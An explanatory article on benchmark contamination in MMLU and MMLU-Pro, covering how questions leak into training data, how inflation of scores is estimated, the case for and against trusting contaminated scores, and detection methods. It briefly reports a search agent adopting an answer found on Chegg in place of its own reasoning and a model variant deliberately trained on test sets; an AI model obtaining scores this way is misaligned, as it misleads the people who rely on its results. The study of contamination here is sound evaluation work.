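# Do multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro still measure capability when models have seen the questions?

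## MMLU-Pro and the ways its questions reach a model

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its 12,032 questions cover 14 subject areas, from law and history to chemistry and engineering. More than half of them come from an older exam, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). When developers release a model, they quote its scores on standard tests like these, called benchmarks, as evidence of how much it knows and how well it reasons.

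Both exams are public. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a model's training data may include the questions and their answers. Researchers disagree on whether a high score still measures capability in that case.

### How a multiple-choice benchmark works

An item is a question with its options and answer key. The answer key is the option the benchmark counts as correct, though it may be wrong, and the other options are distractors. A model's score is its accuracy, the percentage of items on which its choice matches the key.

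There are two common ways to get a choice from a model. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, uses direct answering. The prompt contains up to five solved examples and the new question, and ends with "Answer:". Whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability of coming next counts as its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning, and a script then searches the text for a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, and its script picks an option at random if it finds no letter.

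A model's score can depend heavily on whether it reasons before answering. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 87.2% on MMLU when it answered directly and 88.7% when it reasoned first. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning first raised its score from 53.5% to 72.6%.

The chance level is the score that blind guessing would earn, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Some MMLU-Pro items have fewer than ten options (the average is 9.47), so its chance level is nearer 11%. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A model that knows half the answers would get 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten. When real models don't know an answer, they can often rule out some of the wrong options and so guess better than chance. An answer that a model memorised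 from a copy of the exam counts towards *k* just as much as one it worked out.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

Graduate and undergraduate students assembled MMLU by hand from freely available online material, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. It contains 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional practice. Hendrycks and colleagues supplied no large training set because they wanted to measure what a model had learned from general reading. They argued that people learn law mainly from books and from listening to others, and that models should likewise learn from broad reading rather than from banks of practice questions.

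"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reports that the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, while the smaller versions stayed near chance. Crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%. The paper also checks for leakage. A model should assign unusually high probability to text it has memorised, but GPT-3 was no more accurate in the subjects whose questions had the highest probability. The paper takes this as a sign that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions, and adds that most of them came from PDFs or websites that kept questions and answers on separate pages. However, the check used averages over whole subjects, and GPT-3 was older than the dataset.

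GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU by March 2023, and a year later most of the leading models still scored between 86% and 87%. The test was saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together, near the top, to tell the models apart. Wang and colleagues blamed three faults in MMLU: three distractors per question were too few to stop models from finding shortcuts to the answer, most questions tested knowledge and needed little reasoning, and some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct or had no valid answer.

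To build the replacement, they ran eight small open models on MMLU and discarded the 5,886 of its 13,937 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then added problems from three other sources and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra distractors. Experts checked the results, with Gemini 1.5 Pro flagging distractors that might be correct. The questions in the finished exam come from the following sources.

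| Source | Items | Share | Form in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6,810 | 56.6% | Questions with four options and a key |
| A website of science and engineering problems | 4,083 | 33.9% | Problems with full solutions |
| TheoremQA, a dataset of problems that apply theorems | 598 | 5.0% | Questions with short answers |
| SciBench, a dataset of college science problems | 541 | 4.5% | Questions from college exams |

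The mix of sources differs greatly by subject. All the law, history, philosophy and health items come from MMLU, while 93% of the engineering items come from the website.

At its launch, MMLU-Pro achieved much of what its designers wanted. GPT-4o scored nine points higher than GPT-4-Turbo, compared with one or two points higher on MMLU. Rewording the instructions to the model typically changed scores by about 2%, down from 4–5% on MMLU.

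The new design does little about leakage, which was not one of the three faults. The questions carried over from MMLU had been public as a dataset since 2020, and as exam practice for longer. The other sources were public as well. Mostly the distractors were new in 2024, and the complete MMLU-Pro has since been online under a licence that lets anyone copy it. The filter may have removed some leaked questions by accident, since a question that several small models had memorised would have counted as too easy, but it could not detect leaks into the training data of later models.

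Offering ten options makes guessing less likely to succeed. It doesn't stop a model that has memorised the text of the right answer from choosing it, although it may stop one that has memorised only a letter. Making the questions harder doesn't prevent memorisation either, because the answer to a ten-step problem can be as short and easy to memorise as any other. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher with written reasoning, which suggests that in 2024 it was working out many of its answers, since a model should not need to reason to recite an answer. A model with more recent training data could behave differently.

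### Where scores stand

Models have since closed most of the gap to a perfect score. In late November 2026, the best score on *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, was still 89.8%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at its high reasoning setting. The same model at its low setting and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed at 89.5%, a difference of about 36 questions.

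Google and Anthropic have released newer models, so the figure probably reflects when Artificial Analysis stopped running the test on new releases, and is weak evidence about the limit of what models can do. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro and two other widely cited benchmarks from its main index in version 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5 of the index, and MMLU-Pro is not among them.

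Developers still report MMLU-Pro scores. The aggregator There's AI For That includes developers' own figures in its *MMLU-Pro* table, such as 85.2% for Gemma 4 in April 2026 and 89.6% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May. The original MMLU is also still in use. In June 2026, another aggregator, LLM Stats, listed the best open-source model at 90.6%, fifth in its overall ranking. Developers may use different prompts and settings, so a one-point gap between two such figures means little.

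### Routes of exposure

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, or their equivalents, in a model's training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues, in discussing MMLU-Pro, that models train on text from the whole web, that items can get into that text by many indirect routes, and that testers can rarely rule contamination out.

Benchmark questions reach a model most directly through the dataset itself. Hendrycks and colleagues put MMLU on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a web crawler that collects the files takes the questions, options and answer key together. Taking down the original would not help much. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, forums and derivative datasets. A training text that contains an item word for word, apart from formatting, is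 called an exact duplicate.

Before training its models, the FLUX team searched 62 million documents for exact or near-exact matches with nine benchmarks (*FLUX*, 2026). They found 243 contaminated documents, of which 117 matched MMLU, more than any other benchmark, and these accounted for 322 contaminated instances. The team removed the contaminated documents, a tiny fraction of the collection. But the collection held only about 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and some current models train on hundreds of times as much.

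Exam sites are a separate source, because they had the questions before MMLU existed. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English-French models, identifies an educational website with a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, along with answers and explanations. The site's text is in DCLM, a widely used crawl dataset that the developers of the open model OLMo-2 trained on, so for this subject at least, keeping questions and answers on separate pages did not protect the benchmark.

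The team then searched OLMo-2's training data for all of MMLU's questions and found exact matches for 24% of them, compared with 1% for the earlier OLMo-1. The estimate is rough. It can be too high because it counts stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and too low because it misses copies with different formatting. A match on the question also doesn't show whether the answer appeared with it.

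Benchmark questions can reach a model through web pages that discuss them without reproducing them exactly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the indirect routes. For example, a student might post a question from a medical licensing exam on a forum, leave out the options and get a full explanation in reply. The page then contains everything a model needs to answer the question, but a search for the original wording may miss it.

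After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller collection of questions with good answers. Someone who compiles that collection from practice exams can include MMLU items without knowing it. Distillation, in which one model trains on the output of another, can also pass along items, even from benchmarks whose makers restrict access.

Translations and paraphrases of test questions are harder to find. Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU that Artificial Analysis uses, has about 400 questions in each of 16 languages. A search for the English wording will not find the Swahili or Burmese text. A training text that poses the same problem as a test question in different words is called a semantic duplicate, and training on such texts is called soft contamination.

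A developer can also add the test questions to the training data on purpose to climb a leaderboard. The *Gaperon* team did this openly to learn what a dishonest developer would gain. They trained a variant of their model, called Garlic, on the test sets of several benchmarks, including extra copies with the answer options reordered.

Finally, a model with web access can look up the answer during the test, whatever was in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent, a model that searches and reads web pages before it answers, on 544 medical items from MMLU. On 42 of them, nearly 8%, it retrieved a page that revealed the answer. In a run on another medical exam, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg and adopted it in place of its own reasoning. Nothing entered the training data, so this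 is not contamination in the sense above, despite the paper's title. Testers can prevent it by switching off web search.

### Terms for the effect on a score

Exposure to a question affects a model's score only if it changes the model's answers. Item recall means answering correctly because the model memorised the item, rather than because it knows the fact or method the item tests. Generalisation means correctly answering items, and equivalent versions of them, that were not in training.

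Clean accuracy is the score a model would have had without exposure to the items, and inflation is the reported score minus the clean accuracy. Suppose a share *c* of the items leaked, the model's clean accuracy is *a*, and it recalls a share *r* of the leaked items it would otherwise have got wrong. If the leaked items are as hard as the others, the inflation is roughly *c* × *r* × (1 − *a*). If a quarter of the items leaked and the model recalls half of those it would have got wrong, the inflation is 2.5 points at a clean accuracy of 80% and 7.5 points at 40%, because the weaker model has more wrong answers to correct.

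Testers cannot observe the clean accuracy of a model that has already trained on the items, so they estimate it by comparison. One option is a holdout, a group of items kept out of training for this purpose. Another is a matched fresh set, a group of new, unexposed items meant to match the old ones in subject, style and difficulty. If the new items are harder, the resulting drop in score will be mistaken for inflation.

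Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's questions but does not include them. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, RoBERTa, on about 2,000 additional law questions. It then scored 32.8% on MMLU's professional law items, where chance is 25%. A new exam in the same format cannot detect this kind of training, because the training helps on new items as well as old ones.

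## What a score is taken to show, and the case for and against a contaminated one

People use a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro to support three different claims. The level claim is that the model knows about 90% of the material the exam covers. The ranking claim is that the model is better than one that scored 87%. The trend claim is that models are improving, based on a comparison with earlier models' scores. Contamination affects each claim differently, so a score that is useless as evidence for one may still be good evidence for another.

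One school of educational testing holds that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a test, not to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning. A score supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions, and bolder conclusions need more of them. The most basic conclusion is about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. This inference is sound if the exam questions are independent of the model, drawn at random from a single population and numerous enough. MMLU-Pro has enough questions that a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. But contamination violates the independence assumption, and a longer exam would not fix that.

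### Level, ranking and trend

Inflation directly damages the level claim. If exposure raised a model's score from 85% to 90%, the model would still get only about 85% on new items of the same kind, and readers couldn't tell this from the score alone. Even a clean score supports the claim only if the exam has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

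Rankings are more reliable than absolute scores, because inflation that two models share largely cancels out. A ranking can still be wrong if one model gained more from exposure than the other. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that the contamination a model acquires in training is a property of the training run, so nobody can certify an exam as clean when they publish it.

Contamination is most likely to distort rankings when scores are close. On the *MMLU Pro* leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 92.38%, and 16 models score between 86% and 87%. A small difference in exposure to the questions could reorder those 16, but it would not lift a model from 64% to the top. Test settings can affect such small gaps just as much. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.3 points in Artificial Analysis's results and by 2.8 points in Vals AI's.

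Exposure to the questions may grow over time as copies spread and newer models train on newer text. If it does, scores would rise without any gain in ability, which weakens the trend claim. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.13%, about 18 points below Claude Fable 5.1. If exposure did not raise GPT-4o's score, it would have to correct about 71% of GPT-4o's errors to explain the whole rise.

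Exact copies alone probably could not do that. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on searching very large text collections, flags 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's entries as contaminated in the DCLM collection. Copies at that rate would account for about four of the 18 points if they were spread evenly over easy and hard items. But DCLM's text ends in 2022, before MMLU-Pro existed, so later collections may hold more copies.

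### Recalling a fact and recalling an item

A knowledge test is meant to measure what a model learned from its training data, so it is no objection that the data contained the knowledge being tested. One of the solved biology examples in the standard MMLU-Pro prompt asks which of four processes is not a way to form recombinant DNA. The answer is translation. A model that has read in a textbook that translation makes proteins from RNA can use that fact to answer this question and many others. A model that has only memorised this question and its answer may fail when asked what translation produces.

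A model that learned a fact from a copy of the exam still knows the fact, but the level claim concerns a whole subject, which the exam only samples. A student who learns twenty capital cities from a leaked quiz knows those twenty, but a perfect score no longer shows that the student knows the others. The defence of a contaminated score therefore covers facts that a model met in ordinary reading, but not facts it knows only because they were on the exam.

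The defence is weaker for items that test reasoning. In another of the biology examples, 1 in 400 people has a cancer caused by a recessive allele, and the model must find the share of people who carry the allele but are not expected to develop the disease. The allele's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 0.05, so the share of carriers is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 38/400. Learning this method from training data is as legitimate as learning a fact, but memorising "38/400" is not, because it bypasses the reasoning. The memorised answer is also useless if the figure in the question changes to 1 in 900, which makes the correct answer 58/900.

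In intermediate cases, a model may remember part of a worked solution, or a very similar problem, and fill in the rest. Bean and colleagues note that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether it is right. For those abilities, remembered fragments and closely related material can undermine a test much as copied questions do. On a knowledge question, however, closely related material is where the model learned the fact.

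Benchmark scores do little to distinguish knowledge from reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks of the same kind did. Assuming one ability behind both kinds also predicted models' answers to individual items nearly as well as assuming two. A general ability that raises scores on all benchmarks might explain these results, but the analysis did not separate it out.

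A tester therefore has to look at the questions to judge how far the fact-recall defence applies. In MMLU-Pro, it should apply more to history, which draws on the knowledge-heavy MMLU, than to engineering, which consists mostly of problems with published solutions.

### A formula for inflation

If exposure is unrelated to an item's difficulty and never does harm, the reported score *S* is the clean accuracy *a* plus the inflation:

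*S* = *a* + *c* × *r* × (1 − *a*)

As before, *c* is the share of items exposed and *r* is the chance that exposure corrects an error. In terms of errors, the formula is 1 − *S* = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *cr*), so exposure removes a share *cr* of the errors the model would otherwise make. Solving for the clean accuracy gives *a* = (*S* − *cr*) / (1 − *cr*).

The table applies this to the 89.8% that Artificial Analysis reported for Gemini 3 Pro. The values of *c* and *r* are illustrative, not measurements of that model. The 13.8% comes from *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, which estimates the share of MMLU questions that a web search can find with their answers.

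| Share of items exposed (*c*) | Chance of correcting an error (*r*) | Clean accuracy (*a*) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8% | 0.5 | 89.0% | 0.8 points |
| 13.8% | 1 | 88.2% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 0.5 | 86.4% | 3.4 points |
| 100% | 0.5 | 79.6% | 10.2 points |

With 13.8% of the items exposed, even perfect recall of them adds less than two points to the score. If the model had seen every item and exposure corrected half its errors, its clean error rate would be 20.4%, twice the reported rate. Every row has the same score, so the score alone can't be used to tell which row is closest to the truth.

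*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* estimates the gain differently, by multiplying a model's accuracy by the exposed share and by a fixed factor of 0.4. This formula is unreliable for strong models because its result grows with accuracy, while the room for improvement shrinks. For an accuracy of 89.8% and an exposed share of 13.8%, it gives a gain of 5.0 points, about three times what perfect recall could add if the exposed items have average difficulty.

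The error form of the equation also shows that if *cr* is the same for every model, exposure cuts every error rate by the same proportion, which narrows the gaps but preserves the ranking. If *cr* differs between models, those with close scores can change places. A 0.3-point lead, 89.8% against 89.5%, would vanish if exposure had corrected about 3% of the leader's errors and none of the runner-up's.

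Exposure may depend on difficulty. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Inflation would then be smaller than the formula predicts, because the model would have answered most of the exposed items correctly anyway. Suppose 13.8% of the items leaked and the model recalls all of them. The inflation is 0.7 points if its clean accuracy on those items is 95%, but 5.5 points if it is 60%. The argument fits MMLU-Pro poorly because a third of its items are science and engineering problems from a public website. The formula could therefore overstate or understate inflation.

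Exposure can also lower a score. A forum post may give a wrong answer, or a model may remember an answer's letter from MMLU when MMLU-Pro lists that answer under a different letter. If exposure turns a right answer wrong with probability *h*, it lowers the score by *c* × *h* × *a*. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so the losses cancel the gains when *h* is one ninth of *r*.

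### The case for discarding contaminated scores

Correcting a score requires *c* and *r*, and readers seldom have either. *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes five types of contamination and reports that none of the documents it examined addressed all five, although its outside coders often disagreed about how to classify the documents. The argument against using a contaminated score is that if nobody knows the size of the error, it is more sensible to use a different test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* adds that comparisons with human experts are misleading because a model that has seen an exam is in a different position from a person taking it for the first time. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks largely useless, but it objects to their lack of construct validity, which would remain even if every item were secret.

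The main precedent is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI created in 2024 by selecting 500 tasks from an older benchmark. In each task, a model receives the code of a real Python project and a description of a problem with it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged other developers to do the same.

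OpenAI gave two reasons. First, it had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", cites an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, over 15 turns per task, to draw out memorised details. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task description did not call for. GPT-5.2 identified it in its written reasoning by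 drawing on the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to its tasks, but did not estimate how many points that exposure had added.

The precedent applies only partly to MMLU-Pro. In the coding test, a task can leave out information that even a competent programmer needs to pass, and exposure can supply it. A multiple-choice item lists the right answer among its options, so an expert can choose it without having seen the question before. The exception is an item with a wrong answer key, because the expert's correct answer is marked wrong while a model that has memorised the key gets the mark.

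Contamination is also harder to prove in a multiple-choice exam than in a coding test. A model that reproduces several lines of code with the original comments has almost certainly seen them, whereas a model that picks option C may know the subject. The lack of such evidence is not reassuring, though, because a short answer is easier to memorise than a code change.

Vals AI has also stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models, but it gives saturation as the reason. Saturation and contamination may be connected. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article on Artificial Analysis' decision to replace the exam in its index, suggests contamination as one possible cause of the near-perfect scores.

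### The case for keeping them

Defenders of contaminated scores accept that models see test items in training but think the effect is often too small or too evenly spread to matter. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, concluded that contamination had "very little effect" on the reported results. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) quote that conclusion. They also cite the Llama 3 report, which estimated gains of up to 8 and 14 points on two commonsense tests, PiQA and HellaSwag, so even developers' own estimates of the effect are not always small.

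Bordt and colleagues challenge the assumption that a little contamination makes an evaluation invalid. In their experiments, models could forget test items completely after enough further training on new text. But they also found that contamination had large effects on models trained on less data for their size, so this defence of contaminated scores depends on how the developer trained the model. It is weakest for items that enter during fine-tuning, because the model gets little further training that could make it forget them.

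Another defence is that scores can still rank models even if they don't show how capable each model is. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend using scores this way for ImageNet, a long-used test of image recognition, where models scored lower on a rebuilt version but kept their order. They consider rankings enough to track engineering progress. This defence is weaker for language models if developers differ widely in how much of an exam they have trained their models on.

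Bean and colleagues still call GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, "generally valid" for measuring performance on problems of that kind, even though contamination has probably raised its scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* likewise treats a contaminated score as a less precise but still useful signal of a model's quality.

Another way to keep using the scores is to pool them across many tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that people care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics test, and that many flawed tests together can estimate this better than any one of them. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but contamination mostly pushes scores up. A developer that trained on one public exam has probably trained on others, so pooling public exams would leave much of the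 inflation in place.

Developers can also filter out the suspect items. Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench results for Claude Mythos Preview after OpenAI's announcement. *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of the model, describes the filter it used. An automated auditor estimated how likely each solution was to be memorised, and Anthropic removed any problem flagged for any of the models compared. At a threshold that removed 8–15% of the problems, the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This supports the ranking of the two models but is weaker evidence of how capable each one is, because the remaining problems may be easier or harder than those removed.

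## Checking whether a model has seen the questions

To correct a score for exposure or drop the suspect items, a tester needs to know which questions were in the model's training data. The methods available depend on what the developer has released. If the training data is open, the tester can search it for the questions. If only the model is open, the tester can measure the probability it assigns to the exam's text. For most commercial models, the tester can only search the public web and examine the model's replies.

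### Searching the training data

The standard method is to check for n-gram overlap, meaning runs of *n* consecutive words that appear in both the questions and the training data. The tester converts each question to lowercase, removes punctuation, splits the text into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words, and looks up each run in the training data. This produces a list of flagged questions with the documents that match them. A variant uses strings of 50 characters, so the tester doesn't have to decide what counts as a word in a formula.

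Developers have used different thresholds for contamination. GPT-3's developers searched for matching 13-word runs, according to *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). For its PaLM model, Google counted an item as contaminated if 70% of its eight-word runs matched. Both rules can miss a lightly edited copy. A 20-word question contains eight 13-word runs, and changing its tenth word breaks all of them. The same change leaves five of the question's 13 eight-word runs intact, or 38%, well below Google's threshold.

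The results also depend on which text the tester searches. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, lists the share of each benchmark's questions flagged in several large text collections. In the Pile, a collection from 2020, the share is 13.2% for MMLU and 5.5% for MMLU-Pro. In DCLM, it is 28.4% for MMLU and 16.2% for MMLU-Pro. In six web crawls from the first half of 2025, it ranges from 9.0% to 13.5% for MMLU and from 5.4% to 7.4% for MMLU-Pro, with no clear upward trend.

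But the share can differ greatly from one crawl to the next. For the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, it went from 0.7% to 74.2% and then to 7.3% in three successive crawls on the list, probably because the second picked up a copy of the whole dataset. A search of one collection is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on another.

False alarms are typically matches that don't include the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a search that flagged many items in three datasets whose questions refer to a source text. When the developers read the matches, they found the source texts in the training data but not the questions and answers. In another case, they confirmed that the training data did contain test items, 132 Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), though in a different format from the test.

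Deng and colleagues built a search engine over two open text collections, the Pile and C4. It ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and it worked best when the query combined the question with its correct answer. The team then measured the 13-word overlap between the question and the top one, five or ten documents. This method found contaminated items that ordinary n-gram matching had missed.

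Embedding search can also find reworded copies. A model converts every question and every passage in the training data into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tester then retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to each question's vector. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.90 to remove near-duplicates from a set of newly written exam questions.

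The typical error here is to treat two different problems as the same. The recessive-allele question with a frequency of 1 in 400 would probably score as almost identical to its variant with 1 in 900, although the answers differ, so a person or another model has to read each candidate. Converting and storing a whole training collection is also expensive.

### Searching the web

When the training data is secret, a tester can search the web for the questions instead, assuming that text on the web has probably reached the model. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates this check by sending a question and its correct answer to Google. GPT-5 then reads the results and decides whether the item appears there exactly or almost exactly. A page that only explains the relevant fact does not count, so the tool detects chances to memorise an item rather than to learn the subject.

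Of the questions it sampled, the tool found 45% of those from MMLU and 24% of those from MMLU-Pro online. To check the tool, a researcher searched for 229 questions from 12 benchmarks on four search engines. Of the questions the tool had flagged, 86% were online. However, its accuracy scores imply that it found only about 56% of the questions the researcher found, and that more than a third of those it did not flag were also online. Balepur and colleagues explain that Google gives programs only some of the results it shows people. The 24% for MMLU-Pro is therefore probably too low.

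A simple rule that flagged a question whenever Google returned any result did slightly better than GPT-5's judgement, but the team kept GPT-5 because it explains its decisions. The choice of search engine mattered much more. GPT-5's agreement with the researcher was 0.44 with Google and 0.20 with Tavily, another search service, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, an audit of MMLU and six models, sampled 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The auditors used the Tavily search engine to look up the first 150 characters of each question and kept the text snippets from the top five results. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the snippets and the correct answer appeared there word for word. They flagged 71 questions, or 13.8% of the sample. Another 40.7%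 shared some wording with the snippets but did not meet both conditions.

This procedure can miss contamination when a snippet cuts off before the answer, and it can report contamination falsely when a short answer such as "4" turns up by coincidence. The figures for single subjects are especially unreliable because they rest on few questions. The audit's highest rate, 66.7% for philosophy, is six questions out of nine. Tavily performed poorly in the *BenchMarker* tests, which suggests that the 13.8% figure for MMLU as a whole is too low.

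Web searches have other limits. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that checking six multiple-choice benchmarks cost about $900 in search fees. Search engines also cap the length of a query, which rules out questions with long passages. And a web search can't find private training data, such as questions that a developer bought or paid people to write.

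### Testing for a familiar order or wording

A published dataset lists its questions in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may assign the questions a higher probability in that order than in any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) presents a statistical test based on this idea. The tester divides the dataset into groups of, for example, 50 questions and uses the model to compute the probability of each group in the published order. The tester then shuffles each group many times, for example 250, and computes the probability of each shuffled order.

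The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a preference at least this strong for the published order if the model had not been trained on the file. A value below 0.05 usually counts as a sign of contamination. The test requires the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services do not provide.

The p-value is valid only if the questions are interchangeable. If they are numbered, for instance, any model will assign them a higher probability in numerical order. The researchers therefore inspected each dataset by hand and also ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical literature and could not have seen the benchmarks. They then tested five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL, on eight benchmarks and found no evidence of widespread word-for-word contamination. With 40 tests and a threshold of 0.05, about two would be positive by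 chance even if no model had seen the questions.

The test detects only copies that keep the file's order, so a negative result doesn't rule out that the model was trained on the questions one at a time, from forums and flashcards. The result also applies only to the dataset as a whole, so the tester can't use it to decide which items to drop.

The same idea works within a single question. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the options in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in other orders. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, so a model that has never seen the question should rank the published order first about 4% of the time. The ten options in an MMLU-Pro question can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the tester has to sample them. The test gives some false positives because options often have a natural order, such as numbers,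 which tend to run from low to high, or "all of the above", which comes last. It could also miss a model that saw only the old MMLU version of a question, with fewer options in a different order.

Other tests use only the wording of the question. They are forms of membership inference, which tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a very low probability, while a memorised text contains fewer. One test, Min-K% Prob, uses this difference. The tester has the model compute the probability of each token in the question given the tokens before it, then averages the logarithms of the lowest probabilities, such as the bottom 20%. A high average suggests that the model has seen the text.

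Stock phrases and familiar facts also produce high averages, so a question can look memorised merely because it is easy to predict. There is no natural cut-off either, so the tester has to set one using questions in the same style that the model certainly hasn't seen. Hendrycks and colleagues used a similar signal in their check on GPT-3.

These tests pick up different traces, so researchers sometimes combine them. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) applied Min-K% Prob, the dataset-order test and a third test, TS-Guessing, to 14 models and four benchmarks, including MMLU. The aim was to find pairs of model and benchmark without signs of contamination.

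### Asking the model to reproduce a question

If the developer does not release probabilities, the tester can ask the model to recognise or recite the text. Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) test recognition with a quiz that presents an original test item alongside three copies with a few words changed. The model must pick the original or choose "none of these". A model that has not been exposed to the item has little basis for choosing except which version reads most naturally. This is a likely source of false positives, because careless rewording can make the original easy to identify.

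Prefix completion tests whether a model can recite a question. The tester gives the model the beginning of the question, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with the real text. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to its own benchmark of 3,466 Korean exam questions, most of them with technical diagrams, tables or other images. The team used only questions longer than 150 tokens, because shorter ones often begin with generic instructions. They gave three models the first 35% of each question with its image. In a second run, they added the name and year of the exam as a hint. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each continuation from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the original.

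Lee and colleagues conclude that the test gives no strong evidence of simple memorisation, but that they cannot rule out exposure. Gemini 3 Flash's average rating on the four groups of exams ranged from 10 to 16 without the hint and from 7 to 19 with it. The hint raised the rating in two groups and lowered it in the other two. In the group with the largest fall, from 10.1 to 6.5, the refusal rate rose from 29% to 50%, so the lower rating may only mean that the model attempted fewer questions.

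The evidence is weaker still for the other two models. GPT-5 Mini refused at least 94% of the requests in every group, and Gemini 3 Pro at least 79%. A model that refuses to recite a text may still have memorised it. The team also did not run the test on questions that the models had certainly seen, so it is unclear how often the test would have detected memorisation. It could also miss a model that had memorised the answer to a question but could not recite the question.

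### Guessing a missing wrong answer

TS-Guessing (Testset Slot Guessing) is designed for multiple-choice exams. The tester hides one of the wrong options, shows the model the question and the remaining options, and asks it to supply the missing one. A capable model can work out the right answer, but its knowledge of the subject doesn't tell it how the question writer worded a wrong one, so a model that reproduces the hidden option exactly has probably seen the question. In another version, the tester hides an important word in the question instead.

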